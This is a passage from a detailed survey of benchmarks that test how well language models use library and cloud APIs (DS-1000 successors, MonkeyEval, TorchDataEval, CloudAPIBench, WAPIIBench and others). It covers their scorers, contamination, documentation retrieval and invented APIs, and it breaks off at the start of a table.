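To find realistic code, the researchers searched GitHub for files containing lines from DS-1000 solutions and Stack Overflow answers, which produced 807,198 candidates. They turned suitable pieces of code into standalone functions and removed any that would not run. A language model then wrote a description of each function and a script that generates random inputs for it. The reference solution supplies the expected outputs. Four of the researchers reviewed and edited the final 1,000 tasks by hand.

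By default, each task has 200 inputs, but these can all miss the same edge cases. One task is to calculate a contrastive loss, a quantity used in training neural networks, from two tables of numbers. Its script picks a size of 2 to 128 rows and 16 to 512 columns, and fills both tables with random values. None of the 200 inputs has only one row or a row of zeros, so an answer that fails only in those cases would pass them all.

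The extra inputs still make a difference. In the version of *DSCodeBench* published in 2026, GPT-4o gave an average of 392 answers per run that passed every input and 105 that passed only some, so about a fifth of the answers that passed at least one input were wrong by the benchmark's standard. Many of these would have passed if each task had only one random input. This suggests that an average of 1.6 tests was enough for DS-1000 largely because its programs were short.

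The wording of the descriptions may matter even more. Descriptions averaged 276 words in the 2025 version, where GPT-4o scored 20.2%, and 474 words in the 2026 version, where it scored 39.2%. The newer descriptions also list the steps of the solution. For the contrastive loss, the steps are to normalise both inputs and then multiply them using the Einstein summation convention, which comes close to naming the PyTorch function `einsum`. These instructions reduce the model's need to work out which API to use.

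However, something besides the descriptions probably changed too. DeepSeek-Coder-33B's score on the SciPy tasks fell from 16.1% to 2.7% between the two versions, and longer instructions are unlikely to have caused that.

DSCodeBench has no rules about APIs or keywords. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that inefficient or unsafe code can pass, so the kind of loop that DS-1000 rejects would be acceptable in DSCodeBench.

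### BigCodeBench: many libraries in one benchmark

BigCodeBench (Zhuo, Vu and colleagues, 2025) covers far more libraries. Its 1,140 Python tasks involve 723 function calls from 139 libraries, according to *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026). These include modules that come with Python, such as `random` and `json`. Ouyang and colleagues count only 62 libraries, probably because they leave out the built-in modules.

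Tasks typically combine several libraries, with an average of 2.8 per task according to *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026). The subjects are also more varied than in DS-1000. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026) reproduces a breakdown in which 63% of tasks use a library for computation, such as pandas, 31% for visualisation, and 8% for network access.

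The scorer relies on output tests. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) reports an average of 5.6 tests per task, with branch coverage of about 99%. The tests therefore exercise nearly all of the reference solution, but they may still miss a mistake in an answer that works differently.

Every task has a "Complete" prompt, which describes the function in detail with parameter types and usage examples, and an "Instruct" prompt, which is a short request in ordinary language. Klassert reports that models scored 8.5% lower on average with the Instruct prompt. The original researchers attributed this to missing details, such as how the program should handle errors. As with DSCodeBench, the score depends partly on how much detail the prompt includes.

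The official BigCodeBench leaderboard ranks models by pass@1, using one answer per task, generated without random sampling. It also has a Hard set of about 150 tasks. According to the leaderboard's notes, model developers are responsible for avoiding contamination.

In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, four coding models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored only 6.5% to 23.8% on DS-1000. The leading assistants of 2026 are far more capable, so these scores give little idea of how well those assistants would do.

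### ARBench: programming without the ready-made function

The rules in DS-1000 often encourage a model to use a library's own operations, whereas the 300 tasks in ARBench require it to write machine learning algorithms itself. Liu, Ma and colleagues wanted to know whether models understand these algorithms or have only memorised the calls that run them.

One task is to fit a straight line to data points. A programmer would normally import `LinearRegression` from scikit-learn, but the answer may use only NumPy and must carry out the matrix calculation step by step. The scorer replaces any forbidden import statement with the permitted ones, so an answer that depends on scikit-learn fails. With this method, the researchers don't need to list every forbidden function, which a DS-1000 rule would require.

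OpenAI's o4-mini had the best overall score, at 66.3%, but no model on the leaderboard reached 30% on the hard tasks. Liu, Ma and colleagues conclude that models do well with high-level APIs but struggle without them. Their leaderboard supports only the second half of that claim. It has no scores for the same tasks with the libraries allowed, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from banning the libraries and how much from the tasks.

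A low ARBench score is therefore poor evidence that a model uses libraries badly. The benchmark still tests some API knowledge, because the permitted NumPy functions include fairly specialised ones. For example, the reference solution for the straight-line task calls `np.linalg.inv` to invert a matrix.

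## TorchDataEval, MonkeyEval and BeatNumEval: new and renamed libraries in place of private ones

PandasEval, DS-1000 and their successors all test public libraries. In 2022, Zan and colleagues built three benchmarks for private libraries, using public libraries as stand-ins. TorchDataEval uses TorchData, which was new at the time, while MonkeyEval and BeatNumEval use renamed versions of pandas and NumPy.

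### A library newer than the models

TorchData's pipelines load, filter and rearrange data in a series of steps. Zan and colleagues studied the library's documentation until they knew every API, then wrote 50 tasks based on its usage examples. Two volunteers with long experience in Python checked the tasks. Thirty tasks need one API, 15 need two and five need more. The researchers kept most tasks simple because they worried that harder ones would be beyond the models.

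One task asks for a pipeline that repeats its contents six times. With the comment reworded and an answer added, it looks like this:

```python
from torchdata.datapipes.iter import IterableWrapper
datapipe = IterableWrapper([1, 2, 3])
# make a pipeline that goes through these numbers six times
new_datapipe = datapipe.cycle(6)
```

`IterableWrapper` turns a list into a pipeline, and `cycle` is the required API. A model that has never seen TorchData might still guess it, because Python's standard library has a `cycle` function that also repeats a sequence. The model could also bypass `cycle` by writing `IterableWrapper([1, 2, 3] * 6)`, which repeats the list before wrapping it and produces the same numbers. Such guesses and bypasses may be why models without documentation scored about 7% on TorchDataEval instead of zero.

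### pandas with new words

Zan and colleagues created MonkeyEval by manually replacing the Pandas keywords in the 101 PandasEval problems, and created BeatNumEval from NumpyEval in the same way. They also rewrote the description of every renamed API so that a model could not recognise the original documentation.

One PandasEval problem asks for the rows of a table whose value in a certain column appears in a given list. This is the reference solution, with a shortened comment:

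```python
import pandas as pd
def select_rows_from_column(df, col_name, values):
    # rows of the DataFrame df whose col_name value is in values
    return df[df[col_name].isin(values)]
```

The MonkeyEval version is:

```python
import monkey as mk
def select_rows_from_column(kf, col_name, values):
    # rows of the KnowledgeFrame kf whose col_name value is in values
    return kf[kf[col_name].incontain(values)]
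```

The first line imports `monkey` as `mk`, where the original imports `pandas` as `pd`. The second line renames the table parameter from `df` to `kf` but keeps the function's name and its other two parameters. The comment mentions a KnowledgeFrame but still describes the task in ordinary English.

In the last line, `isin` becomes `incontain`. Zan and colleagues write `iscontain` in the text of their paper but `incontain` in their code example and list of keywords. The square brackets don't change. As in pandas, the inner pair picks out a column and the outer pair keeps the rows that pass the check.

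Some of the new names are close to the old ones, such as `sort_the_values` for `sort_values` and `get_max` for `max`. Others differ more, such as `sipna` for `dropna` and `traversal` for `iterrows`. A pandas programmer would understand many of the new names but could hardly guess them. With a hundred attempts per problem, Codex 12B solved only 7.31% of MonkeyEval, compared with 64.37% of PandasEval.

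### Running code for a library that does not exist

The tests can only run if calls to `monkey` execute real code. *ExploraCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that replaces each new name in the model's answer with the original, so `kf[kf[col_name].incontain(values)]` turns back into the pandas line above, and then runs the result with pandas. If the model may see outputs and error messages, the program puts the new names back into them, so an error about a DataFrame reaches the model as an error about a KnowledgeFrame.

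If a model writes the original name `isin`, a program that only translates the new names back will leave it unchanged, and the code will run. The scorer therefore has to reject the original names as well. The scorer used in 2022 presumably did, because Codex would often have fallen back on the original pandas names, and its pass@1 would hardly have dropped from 18.88% to 1.47% if those had worked.

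An answer can also avoid the renamed APIs. In the example above, `kf[[v in values for v in kf[col_name]]]` checks each value with Python's `in` operator instead of `incontain`.

### How much the documentation helped

Zan and colleagues compared four conditions: no documentation, documentation of the APIs in the reference solution (the oracle setting), documentation found by retrieval, and documentation chosen by people. For each API, the prompt included its name, signature and the first sentence of its description.

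The retrieval program contains two small language models. One converts the task description into a 768-dimensional vector, and the other does the same for each API's documentation. The program then ranks the APIs by the dot product of the two vectors. Zan and colleagues trained it on 40.3 million examples from code that uses 31 public libraries, hoping it would also work on libraries it had not seen.

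For the fourth condition, three programmers who knew Python but not the benchmarks chose from the five top-ranked APIs and voted on the final selection. They did not see the API signatures, because signatures had led people to make worse choices in earlier trials.

These are the pass@1 scores in percent for CodeGen, an openly available coding model, and for Codex:

| Model and documentation | TorchDataEval | MonkeyEval | BeatNumEval |
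|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M, none | 6.72 | 0.95 | 5.15 |
| CodeGen 350M, the right APIs | 9.84 | 2.14 | 9.47 |
| CodeGen 350M, top two retrieved | 7.52 | 2.46 | 6.65 |
| CodeGen 350M, chosen by people | 8.08 | 2.14 | 9.47 |
| Codex 12B, none | 7.16 | 1.47 | 6.95 |
| Codex 12B, the right APIs | 25.03 | 3.58 | 8.59 |
| Codex 12B, top two retrieved | 17.98 | 1.92 | 9.54 |

With documentation, CodeGen's score on TorchDataEval rose from 6.72% to 9.84%, equivalent to about one and a half more tasks out of 50, while Codex gained the equivalent of nine. Without documentation, the two models scored almost the same, even though Codex was more than thirty times larger, so its advantage came from making better use of the documentation.

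In their 2023 paper, Zan and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger version of Codex, code-davinci-002:

| Documentation | TorchDataEval | MonkeyEval | BeatNumEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.08 | 3.40 | 20.18 |
| The right APIs | 44.10 | 15.93 | 31.54 |
| The right APIs, with usage examples | 44.80 | 19.16 | 32.84 |
| Top five retrieved | 20.36 | 17.00 | 26.81 |
| Chosen by people | 15.24 | 14.97 | 29.19 |

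On TorchDataEval, retrieval gave only about a third of the gain that the right documentation gave, although each library had only about 200 APIs to search. A company's library may have thousands. When people chose the APIs instead, this model did no better on TorchDataEval or MonkeyEval, though the smaller models often did.

Models also failed on TorchDataEval in the oracle setting, where they were shown the right API. Zan and colleagues found that in these failures, weaker models often didn't call the API at all, while stronger models usually called it but used it incorrectly.

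The researchers based the TorchDataEval tasks on the usage examples in the documentation, so a model given those examples may see something close to the answer. CodeGen 350M scored 13.12% with examples alone and 7.22% with the name, signature and description. But code-davinci-002 scored lower with examples alone (38.18%) than with that basic information (44.10%), so the overlap can't have given that model many answers.

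The scores in the two papers are not directly comparable. CodeGen 350M, without documentation, scored 0.95% on MonkeyEval in the 2022 paper and 2.38% in the 2023 paper. The earlier score was the best across ten temperatures and the later one used only one of those ten, so the earlier score should have been at least about as high if nothing else had changed.

### Whether renaming tests more than translation

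The main advantage of renaming is that every MonkeyEval problem has a counterpart in PandasEval that requires the same logic. When a model does much worse on the MonkeyEval version, the changed names are almost certainly the reason. TorchDataEval problems have no such counterparts, so a low score there could also mean that the tasks are hard.

The drawback is that the renamed library still works like pandas. A KnowledgeFrame has rows and columns, which are selected with square brackets. Parameters such as `by` and `ascending` are not renamed, so the sorting call from the introduction would become `kf.sort_the_values(by="population", ascending=False)`. A model that knows pandas could write the pandas solution and then look up each API's new name. With a real private library, it would have to learn how the library organises its data and which calls depend on which. Zan and colleagues acknowledge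 that their renamed libraries may not give a valid and fair test of private-library use.

The stronger Codex model solved 54% of PandasEval without documentation, but at most 19.16% of MonkeyEval in the oracle setting, where it had the right documentation. This gap suggests that the task is more than translation, or that translation is itself hard.

Part of that gap may come from the oracle setting. Most pandas problems have several solutions, but the prompt gave the new names for only one of them, so a model that would normally solve the problem another way lacked the names it needed. The MonkeyEval score was one point higher with five retrieved APIs, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence.

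As a control, Zan and colleagues also gave the same Codex model the right documentation for the original pandas problems, and its score fell slightly, from 54% to 52%. On the renamed problems, the right documentation raised the score from 3.40% to 15.93%. So for a model of that period, MonkeyEval did test the ability to work from documentation. The objection is more serious for today's models, which can presumably swap one name for another much more easily.

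BeatNumEval has a more basic problem, which is that many NumPy calculations use ordinary symbols such as `+` and `[]`, and renaming doesn't change these. Zan and colleagues give the example `a[:, None]+b*2`, which adds two arrays after changing the shape of one and contains no API name. The NumpyEval snippet that flattens a column of three numbers can also be completed without one. BeatNum renames `reshape` to `change_shape_to` and `flatten` to `convert_into_one_dim`, but `x[:, 0]` still gives the right answer.

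This probably explains most of the stronger Codex's score on BeatNumEval without documentation, which was 20.18% with one attempt and 60.28% with ten. It also fits the results of CodeGenAPI, a version of CodeGen that the researchers trained further on public code with API documentation inserted. With the right documentation, this training roughly doubled the 350M model's score on TorchDataEval, from 9.84% to 20.23%, but raised its score on BeatNumEval only from 9.47% to 9.62%. A high BeatNumEval score is therefore poor evidence that a model can use an unfamiliar library.

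### How the stand-ins became familiar

CodeLlama's 80.2% on MonkeyEval is the most striking sign that later models had learned these benchmarks. *EVOR*, which introduced a retrieval method for code generation, reports that score along with 70.3% on BeatNumEval and 54.0% on TorchDataEval, all without documentation. ChatGPT (a GPT-3.5 version) scored 38.6% on MonkeyEval, 27.7% on BeatNumEval and 42.0% on TorchDataEval.

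Contamination is a plausible explanation for CodeLlama's high MonkeyEval score, but a scorer that accepted the original pandas names could also produce it, since ordinary pandas code would then pass. Reading the answers would show which explanation is right, because if a model writes `incontain` without being given the documentation, the word must have been in its training data.

A newer set of renamed tasks, MonkBeatEval, gives some support to the contamination explanation. Wang and colleagues took 50 pandas and NumPy tasks from a different benchmark, each requiring several APIs, and converted them with an extended version of the same word lists. They also removed hints such as "using np.linspace" from the descriptions. Without documentation, GPT-3.5 solved only 3.40% of the set. The tasks are harder than those in MonkeyEval and the version of GPT-3.5 was slightly different, but the drop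 from 38.6% is what one would expect if the model had seen the older tasks but not the newer ones.

TorchData's release date affects whether a model could have seen the library in training, and the sources differ in how precisely they give it. In 2022, Zan and colleagues wrote only that TorchData came out after October 2021, when CodeGen's training data ended, and that GitHub had no code using it. In 2023, they gave the date as May 2022. The library is new to CodeGen on either account, but the 2022 statement doesn't establish whether it is new to a model with training data up to early 2022. An official release date is also an imperfect guide, since open-source code is often public before its release.

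Wang and colleagues tested five models' familiarity with TorchData by asking each to name five of its APIs. GPT-4-0613, whose training data ended in September 2021, invented names such as `torchdata.datasets.Files`. GPT-4-1106-preview, with training data up to April 2023, named real APIs such as `FileOpener`. Two open models, DeepSeekCoder and CodeQwen1.5, also named real ones.

Listing real API names is good evidence that a model knows the library. Inventing names is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a model may fail to list an API on request and still use it correctly in a program. GPT-3.5 also invented names in this test, yet a closely related version had scored 42.0% on TorchDataEval without documentation. That version may have guessed well, found bypasses or seen the benchmark, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

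NdonnxEval and NumbaEval replaced TorchData with less familiar libraries in 2026.

### Longer tasks

Well before that, Zan and colleagues had tried to fix another weakness of TorchDataEval, its short and simple tasks. They were surprised at how well models did on it, and in 2023 they added TorchDataComplexEval. Its 50 tasks come from real GitHub projects that process text, images or audio, and often require more than ten APIs.

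The stronger Codex solved 6.12% of the tasks without documentation and 15.80% with the right documentation and usage examples. Even when people chose from the retrieval results, they selected every required API for only about 5% of the tasks.

Taking tasks from GitHub makes them realistic, but a later model may have been trained on the original projects even if it was not trained on the benchmark.

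Wang and colleagues used two further sets. One, Torchdata-Github, already existed and has 50 tasks adapted from GitHub projects, each with three to eight APIs. Wang and colleagues added files that some of its tests needed.

They built the other set, Torchdata-Manual, themselves. For each task, they drew 15 TorchData APIs at random and had GPT-4o draft a problem that used as many of them as possible. They then selected plausible drafts and rewrote them by hand, and two experienced programmers reviewed the results. The finished tasks require 8 to 14 different APIs. Random selection covers the library well, but it may produce combinations that few programmers would need.

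The paper is inconsistent about the size of Torchdata-Manual. The main text has 100 tasks, while the appendix on its construction has 50.

The table gives pass@1 in percent under three conditions. "Trial runs" refers to ExploraCoder, which splits a task into small steps, writes and runs several short programs for each step, and passes what it learns to the next step.

| Model | Github: no documentation | Github: retrieval | Github: trial runs | Manual: no documentation | Manual: retrieval | Manual: trial runs |
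|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 | 1.70 | 6.00 | 10.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 7.00 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 3.50 | 10.09 | 15.43 | 0 | 1.12 | 16.49 |
| GPT-4-1106-preview | 7.43 | – | – | 0.16 | 3.19 | 14.62 |

GPT-4-1106-preview could name real TorchData APIs but solved almost none of Torchdata-Manual without help, so its low score cannot come simply from never having seen the library. The tasks test both knowledge of the library and the ability to keep a long chain of calls consistent, so a poor result doesn't show which one is missing.

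In one example of a broken chain, the task was to read text files, group the lines into paragraphs and arrange the paragraphs in shuffled batches. With retrieved documentation, GPT-3.5 connected `FileLister` directly to `LineReader`, but `FileLister` produces file names and `LineReader` needs opened files. With trial runs, the model put `IoPathFileOpener` between them and solved the task. The mistake was in how two APIs fit together, much like the missing `asarray` call in the ndonnx example.

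On Torchdata-Github, 29.64% of GPT-4-0613's answers with retrieved documentation ran without an error, but only 10.09% passed the tests.

Trial runs improve results but use more tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). ExploraCoder used about 56,000 tokens per task, compared with about 10,000 for simple retrieval. Trial runs also make scores harder to compare, because a model that is allowed to run code while working has a much easier task than one that must write correct code from the documentation alone.

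### Changing more than the names

EVOR addressed the translation objection by changing how a library works. It started from DS-1000 tasks for SciPy and TensorFlow and made three kinds of change. It replaced API names with synonyms, such as `pile` for `stack`, as Zan and colleagues had done, and also renamed arguments. It merged pairs of similar APIs into one, with a new argument to choose between the two functions. It also created new classes, including a single `SparseMatrix` that covers all of SciPy's sparse matrix types.

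A merged API is harder to handle by translating old names into new ones. SciPy has `griddata` and `interp1d`, which both estimate values between known data points. In the altered library, one API replaces both. A model that looks up the new name for `interp1d` will find the merged API, but it must also read how to select the right behaviour. This is closer to what a programmer faces when a library changes. The EVOR researchers chose invented changes over a real update because models might already have been trained on the real one.

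The search is also more realistic because the documentation has 3,920 files for the altered SciPy and 5,754 for the altered TensorFlow, compared with roughly 200 APIs in the earlier stand-ins.

CodeLlama solved 11.3% of the 142 SciPy tasks without documentation and 16.9% with simple retrieval. EVOR's method, which runs draft programs and uses the results to improve its searches, raised this to 31.2%. On the 45 TensorFlow tasks, the corresponding scores were 17.8%, 37.8% and 53.3%. The last score represents only 24 solved tasks and has a Wilson interval of 39% to 67%.

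The scores without documentation are far below CodeLlama's 80.2% on MonkeyEval, but they are not zero. Some tasks may still be solvable with plain Python or with parts of the library that the researchers did not change. Scores for the same models on the original SciPy and TensorFlow tasks would help show how much of the difficulty comes from the changes.

Once they are public, altered libraries can leak into training data as easily as renamed ones. Renaming is an easy partial defence, since a benchmark author could generate new names for every test. Having memorised `incontain` would then not help a model, although it might still have memorised how to solve the underlying pandas problem.

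## CloudAPIBench: checking that a call is valid without running it

MonkeyEval's scorer can run a model's answer because real pandas code runs behind the new names. Calls to cloud services are harder to test. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure rent out storage, computing power and other services over the internet, and programs use their Python libraries for tasks such as deleting files or adding users to an account. To run such a call, a scorer would need an account with the right permissions, and the call might cost money or change a real system. CloudAPIBench, which Amazon researchers introduced in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, checks only whether the call is valid.

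### Common and rare APIs

The benchmark has 622 short Python tasks. Each prompt imports a library, sets up a client (the object through which a program talks to a service) and describes the next call in a comment. Here is one for AWS, with the comment reworded:

```python
import boto3
client = boto3.client("iam")
# put an existing user into a group
response = client.
```

boto3 is the AWS library for Python, and IAM is the service that manages users and their permissions. The prompt stops just before the name of the required API, `add_user_to_group`.

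The researchers had Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write the comments from each API's official description, and they corrected the problems they noticed. Some comments nearly contain the API's name. In one Azure task, the model has to send DTMF tones (telephone keypad sounds), and the API is `send_dtmf_tones`. But in another, the model has to get the latest upgrade details of a deployment, and it could hardly guess that the API is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`.

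The researchers estimated how familiar each API was by counting how often its name appeared as a function call or definition in The Stack v2, a large public collection of source code. They counted only files related to AWS or Azure. They classed APIs with 0 to 10 occurrences as low frequency, those with 11 to 100 as medium, and those with 101 or more as high. The published percentages imply that the three groups contain 267, 150 and 205 tasks, respectively.

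This is a fairly direct measure of familiarity for StarCoder2, a family of models trained on The Stack v2. For GPT-4o, whose training data is not public, it is only a rough guide. Counting names can also mislead. Many AWS services have an API called `list_tags_for_resource`, so uses of a popular one could make a rare one look common. The researchers used rules to reduce these errors but acknowledge that the counts are noisy. They also chose APIs with a similar spread in the number of required arguments in each group, so that the rare ones would not be harder to call just because they needed more arguments.

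### Binding a call to an empty function

The scorer compares each call with an empty function, or stub, that has the documented signature. For the task above, the stub would look roughly like this:

```python
def add_user_to_group(*, GroupName, UserName):
    pass
```

Python matches each argument in a call to one of the stub's parameters, a step called binding. It fails if a required parameter gets no value or if an argument matches no parameter. These four answers show how the check works:

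| Generated call | Result |
|---|---|
| `client.add_user_to_group(GroupName="editors", UserName="amina")` | Valid |
| `client.add_user_to_group(UserName="amina")` | Invalid: `GroupName` is missing |
| `client.add_user_to_group(GroupName="editors", UserName="amina", Role="admin")` | Invalid: the API has no `Role` parameter |
| `client.attach_user_to_group(GroupName="editors", UserName="amina")` | Invalid: the API does not exist |

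Real mistakes can be subtler. In a task that required `complete_lifecycle_action`, Google's CodeGemma-7B chose the right API and got three arguments right, but it added `LifecycleHookToken` when the real parameter is `LifecycleActionToken`.

A model might also answer with `client.remove_user_from_group(GroupName="editors", UserName="amina")`. That API exists and takes the same two arguments, but it does the opposite of the task. The paper's appendix lists calls to an existing but wrong API as invalid, so this answer would fail. The score therefore measures the choice of API as well as the form of the call.

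In a few tasks, more than one API would work. The researchers listed all the suitable ones they could think of, and a call passes if it matches any of them. A good alternative that they overlooked would count as a failure.

### What a valid call can still get wrong

Binding ignores values, so `client.add_user_to_group(GroupName="amina", UserName="editors")` passes even though the group and user names are swapped. A call with the number 7 as the user name would also pass. Many AWS parameters take a dictionary that has required fields, and a stub that only lists the parameters cannot check those fields. The scorer also cuts off the answer after the first call, so it doesn't check whether the rest of the program uses the response properly.

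*Hallucination Inspector* (2026) reports similar gaps in a tool that looks up the API elements in code that a model has updated to use a different API. The tool raised no false alarms, but it failed to catch arguments of the wrong type or invented methods that shared a name with a real one.

Checking calls is also easier in CloudAPIBench than in ordinary programs, because each prompt sets up the client and the expected API is known in advance. In most Python code, a checker must first work out what kind of object each variable holds. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods*, tested tools that inspect code without running it on answers from six mostly older models to DS-1000, BigCodeBench and a third benchmark. Between 8.1% and 40% of the answers used library features that do not exist. The tools caught 14% to 85% of these cases, depending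 on the tool, the model and the benchmark. They also raised false alarms. Half of the GPT-4 answers to DS-1000 tasks flagged by Pyright, one of the better tools, were fine.

### The 2024 results

The researchers generated one answer per task from each model, without random sampling. The table shows the percentage of valid calls for four of the twelve models they tested, with HumanEval scores as a measure of general coding ability.

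| Model | Rare APIs (low frequency) | Medium frequency | Common APIs (high frequency) | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 11.61 | 37.33 | 84.39 | 31.44 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 24.72 | 57.33 | 88.78 | 44.15 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 34.83 | 70.00 | 90.24 | 52.45 |
| GPT-4o | 38.58 | 78.67 | 93.66 | 90.20 |

All of these models, from the smallest to GPT-4o, did well on common APIs and failed on most of the rare ones. GPT-4o beat DeepSeekCoder-33B by 38 points on HumanEval but by less than 4 points on rare APIs, a difference of ten tasks that could easily be due to chance. General coding ability apparently helps little when a model has to recall a name it has rarely or never seen.

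GPT-4o invented an API in 53% of its failures on rare APIs, called the right API with the wrong arguments in 34%, and chose a real but wrong API in 13%. Cipollone and colleagues found that newer models chose a real but wrong API more often than they invented one. They also tested different libraries, so it is hard to say how much of the change comes from better models.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

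### Why documentation helped, and when it hurt

The researchers then gave StarCoder2-3B the documentation of the required API (the oracle setting) and varied how much of it the prompt included:

| Documentation in the prompt | Tokens added, on average | Valid calls, all tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.80 |
| Name | 36 | 52.73 |
| Name and short description | 79 | 53.22 |
| Specification | 53 | 86.82 |
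| Full documentation | 685 | 88.75 |

The specification consists of the API's name and a list of its required and optional arguments. It worked nearly as well as the full documentation with less than a tenth of the text. However, the check only tests whether a call fits the signature, which is almost exactly what the specification contains. A model could pass by copying the required arguments and filling in any values. The jump to 86.82% shows that StarCoder2-3B could follow a signature, but it may overstate how many calls would have done what the task asked.

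With retrieval, the model first wrote a draft call, and a program used the draft to search for the documentation of similar APIs. The researchers controlled the accuracy of the search to study its effect. When the search returned one API and was right half the time, StarCoder2-3B improved from 11.61% to 46.07% on rare APIs but fell from 84.39% to 67.32% on common ones. The model needed a search accuracy above 80% to do as well on common APIs as it did without documentation.

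GPT-4o's score on common APIs fell further, from 93.66% to 54.63%, close to the 50% of cases in which the documentation was right. The model seems to have followed the documentation rather than what it had learned in training, even when the documentation described the wrong API.

The researchers got better results by searching only when the model seemed to need help. Their program searched if the drafted API was missing from an index of APIs, or if the model had assigned a probability below 0.8 to any part of the API's name. GPT-4o then scored 94.15% on common APIs and 55.43% on rare ones, using the same unreliable search. A check for invented APIs can therefore also help a model while it writes code.

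### Comparing a request before it is sent

*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) introduced WAPIIBench, which uses an alternative to binding to test calls without contacting the service. It also checks the values of the arguments. WAPIIBench covers web APIs, which a program uses by sending requests over the internet. An endpoint, the counterpart of a single API here, is a web address combined with a method such as GET (usually for reading data) or POST (often for creating something). The benchmark has 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack.

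One task is to create a calendar with a given name and time zone. The scorer runs the model's JavaScript code but intercepts the request before it leaves the computer. It then compares the request's address, method and arguments with the expected ones. A request with the wrong time zone would pass a binding check but fail this comparison.

Wrong argument values were fairly common. When open models used a correct argument name, they gave it the right value 53% to 84% of the time, compared with 95% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o solved 60% of the tasks, and the best open model, Code Llama 70B, solved 30%.

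Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, repeated the test and tried to reduce the errors. GPT-4o scored 58% this time. The open models that produced runnable code averaged 13%, and about 31% of their endpoints did not exist. In an easier version, which supplies the endpoint, GPT-4o scored 59%, down from 77% in the first paper. The researchers attribute the differences between the papers to minor changes in the prompt and the code. If so, scores from even slightly different setups are risky to compare, because such changes lowered this one by 18 points.

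The most effective single method was constrained decoding, in which a program rules out any next token that would break the service's published specification. This prevented the models from inventing endpoints and parameters, and it raised the open models' average score from 13% to 28%. But about 81% of their answers ran, so roughly half of all answers were valid requests that did not match the task.

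Retrieval reduced invented endpoints by 82% but led models to add arguments that the tasks did not ask for. A typical one was Asana's `opt_pretty`, which only makes the response easier for people to read. A request with this argument would probably do what the user wanted, but WAPIIBench marks it as wrong because it differs from the expected one. Comparing whole requests can therefore be too strict in cases where binding is too lenient.

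### How often newer models invent APIs and packages

The models in these web API tests were fairly old. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often newer models' answers contain an invented package, import, function or argument. It used 200 conversations about programming in Python, Scala, R and Elixir, with three answers in each. Claude Opus 4.5 invented something in 25.7% of its answers, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning in 32.2%. With web search, GPT-5.2's rate was about half as high, at 15.8%, but Claude's was slightly higher, at 29.0%.

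These rates are high partly because the questions are obscure and partly because a single invented item counts against the whole answer. One question asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular way of keeping a cluster of computers in sync. The judge was another language model, GPT-5-mini with web search, which may have made mistakes. In *Hallucination Inspector*, half of the cases that a language-model judge flagged in one set of answers were valid.

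Invented packages are rarer. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) collected nearly 200,000 answers from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Spracklen and colleagues had used the same prompts on earlier models and measured averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The only open model in the newer test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, so the gap between open and commercial models may have closed.

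Invented packages are also a security risk, because an attacker can publish malware under a name that models tend to invent and wait for programmers to install it. All five models had 104 invented names in common. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the package registries had since removed.

The rate depends on what the checker treats as real. Churilov's earlier figures were about a quarter higher, partly because the package lists were out of date and partly because some packages have different names for installation and import (`scikit-learn` is imported as `sklearn`). *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) gives a rate of 24.7% for eight small open models, which would rise to 32.3% if the checker wrongly counted Python's own modules and those of other languages as invented packages. CloudAPIBench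 has a similar weakness because it takes its AWS signatures from one version of boto3 and would reject an API added in a later version.

### Four less common libraries

Ordinary Python libraries are easier to run than cloud services, so researchers can test code that uses rare APIs by running it and checking the results. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests 1,017 APIs this way, from Polars, Ibis, GeoPandas and Ivy. The first three are for working with data, and Ivy offers a common interface to several machine learning libraries. Fewer than 100,000 Python files on GitHub import each of the four libraries, compared with more than five million for pandas.

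Each API has one task, made from the examples in its documentation. The prompt contains the code before the API call and the output from running the complete example, and the model has to write the missing call. For Ivy's `add`, the prompt contains the arrays `[1, 2, 3]` and `[4, 5, 6]` and the expected result `[5, 7, 9]`. An answer passes if running it gives the expected result. The model is instructed to use an API, but the scorer compares only results, so `x + y` would presumably pass too.

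Without documentation, four models averaged between 18% and 41% on the four libraries, compared with 56% on a set of 139 pandas APIs. This fits the finding that models do better with common APIs, but frequency doesn't fully explain the scores. Models did best on Ivy, at 41%, and solved only about 22% of the GeoPandas tasks, although nearly three times as many files import GeoPandas. A rare API can be easy if it works like a common one, and many Ivy functions resemble those in PyTorch and TensorFlow, which models know well.

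Documentation helped a lot. On Ibis, the average rose from 19% to 57% with documentation for five retrieved APIs, and to 74% with documentation for only the required API. Examples seemed to matter most. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder scored between 66% and 82% on the four libraries with the full retrieved documentation, but between 22% and 39% when the examples were deleted. Deleting the parameter lists made little difference.

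At first sight this contradicts CloudAPIBench, where a list of arguments was nearly enough. But the documentation in this experiment included the very example from which the researchers had made the task, so the model could copy the answer. The example also made the right API easier to find. For a fairer test, they took 133 Ivy APIs with several examples and supplied the correct API's documentation with an example that did not match the task. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

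| Model | No documentation | Documentation with a different example | Documentation without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
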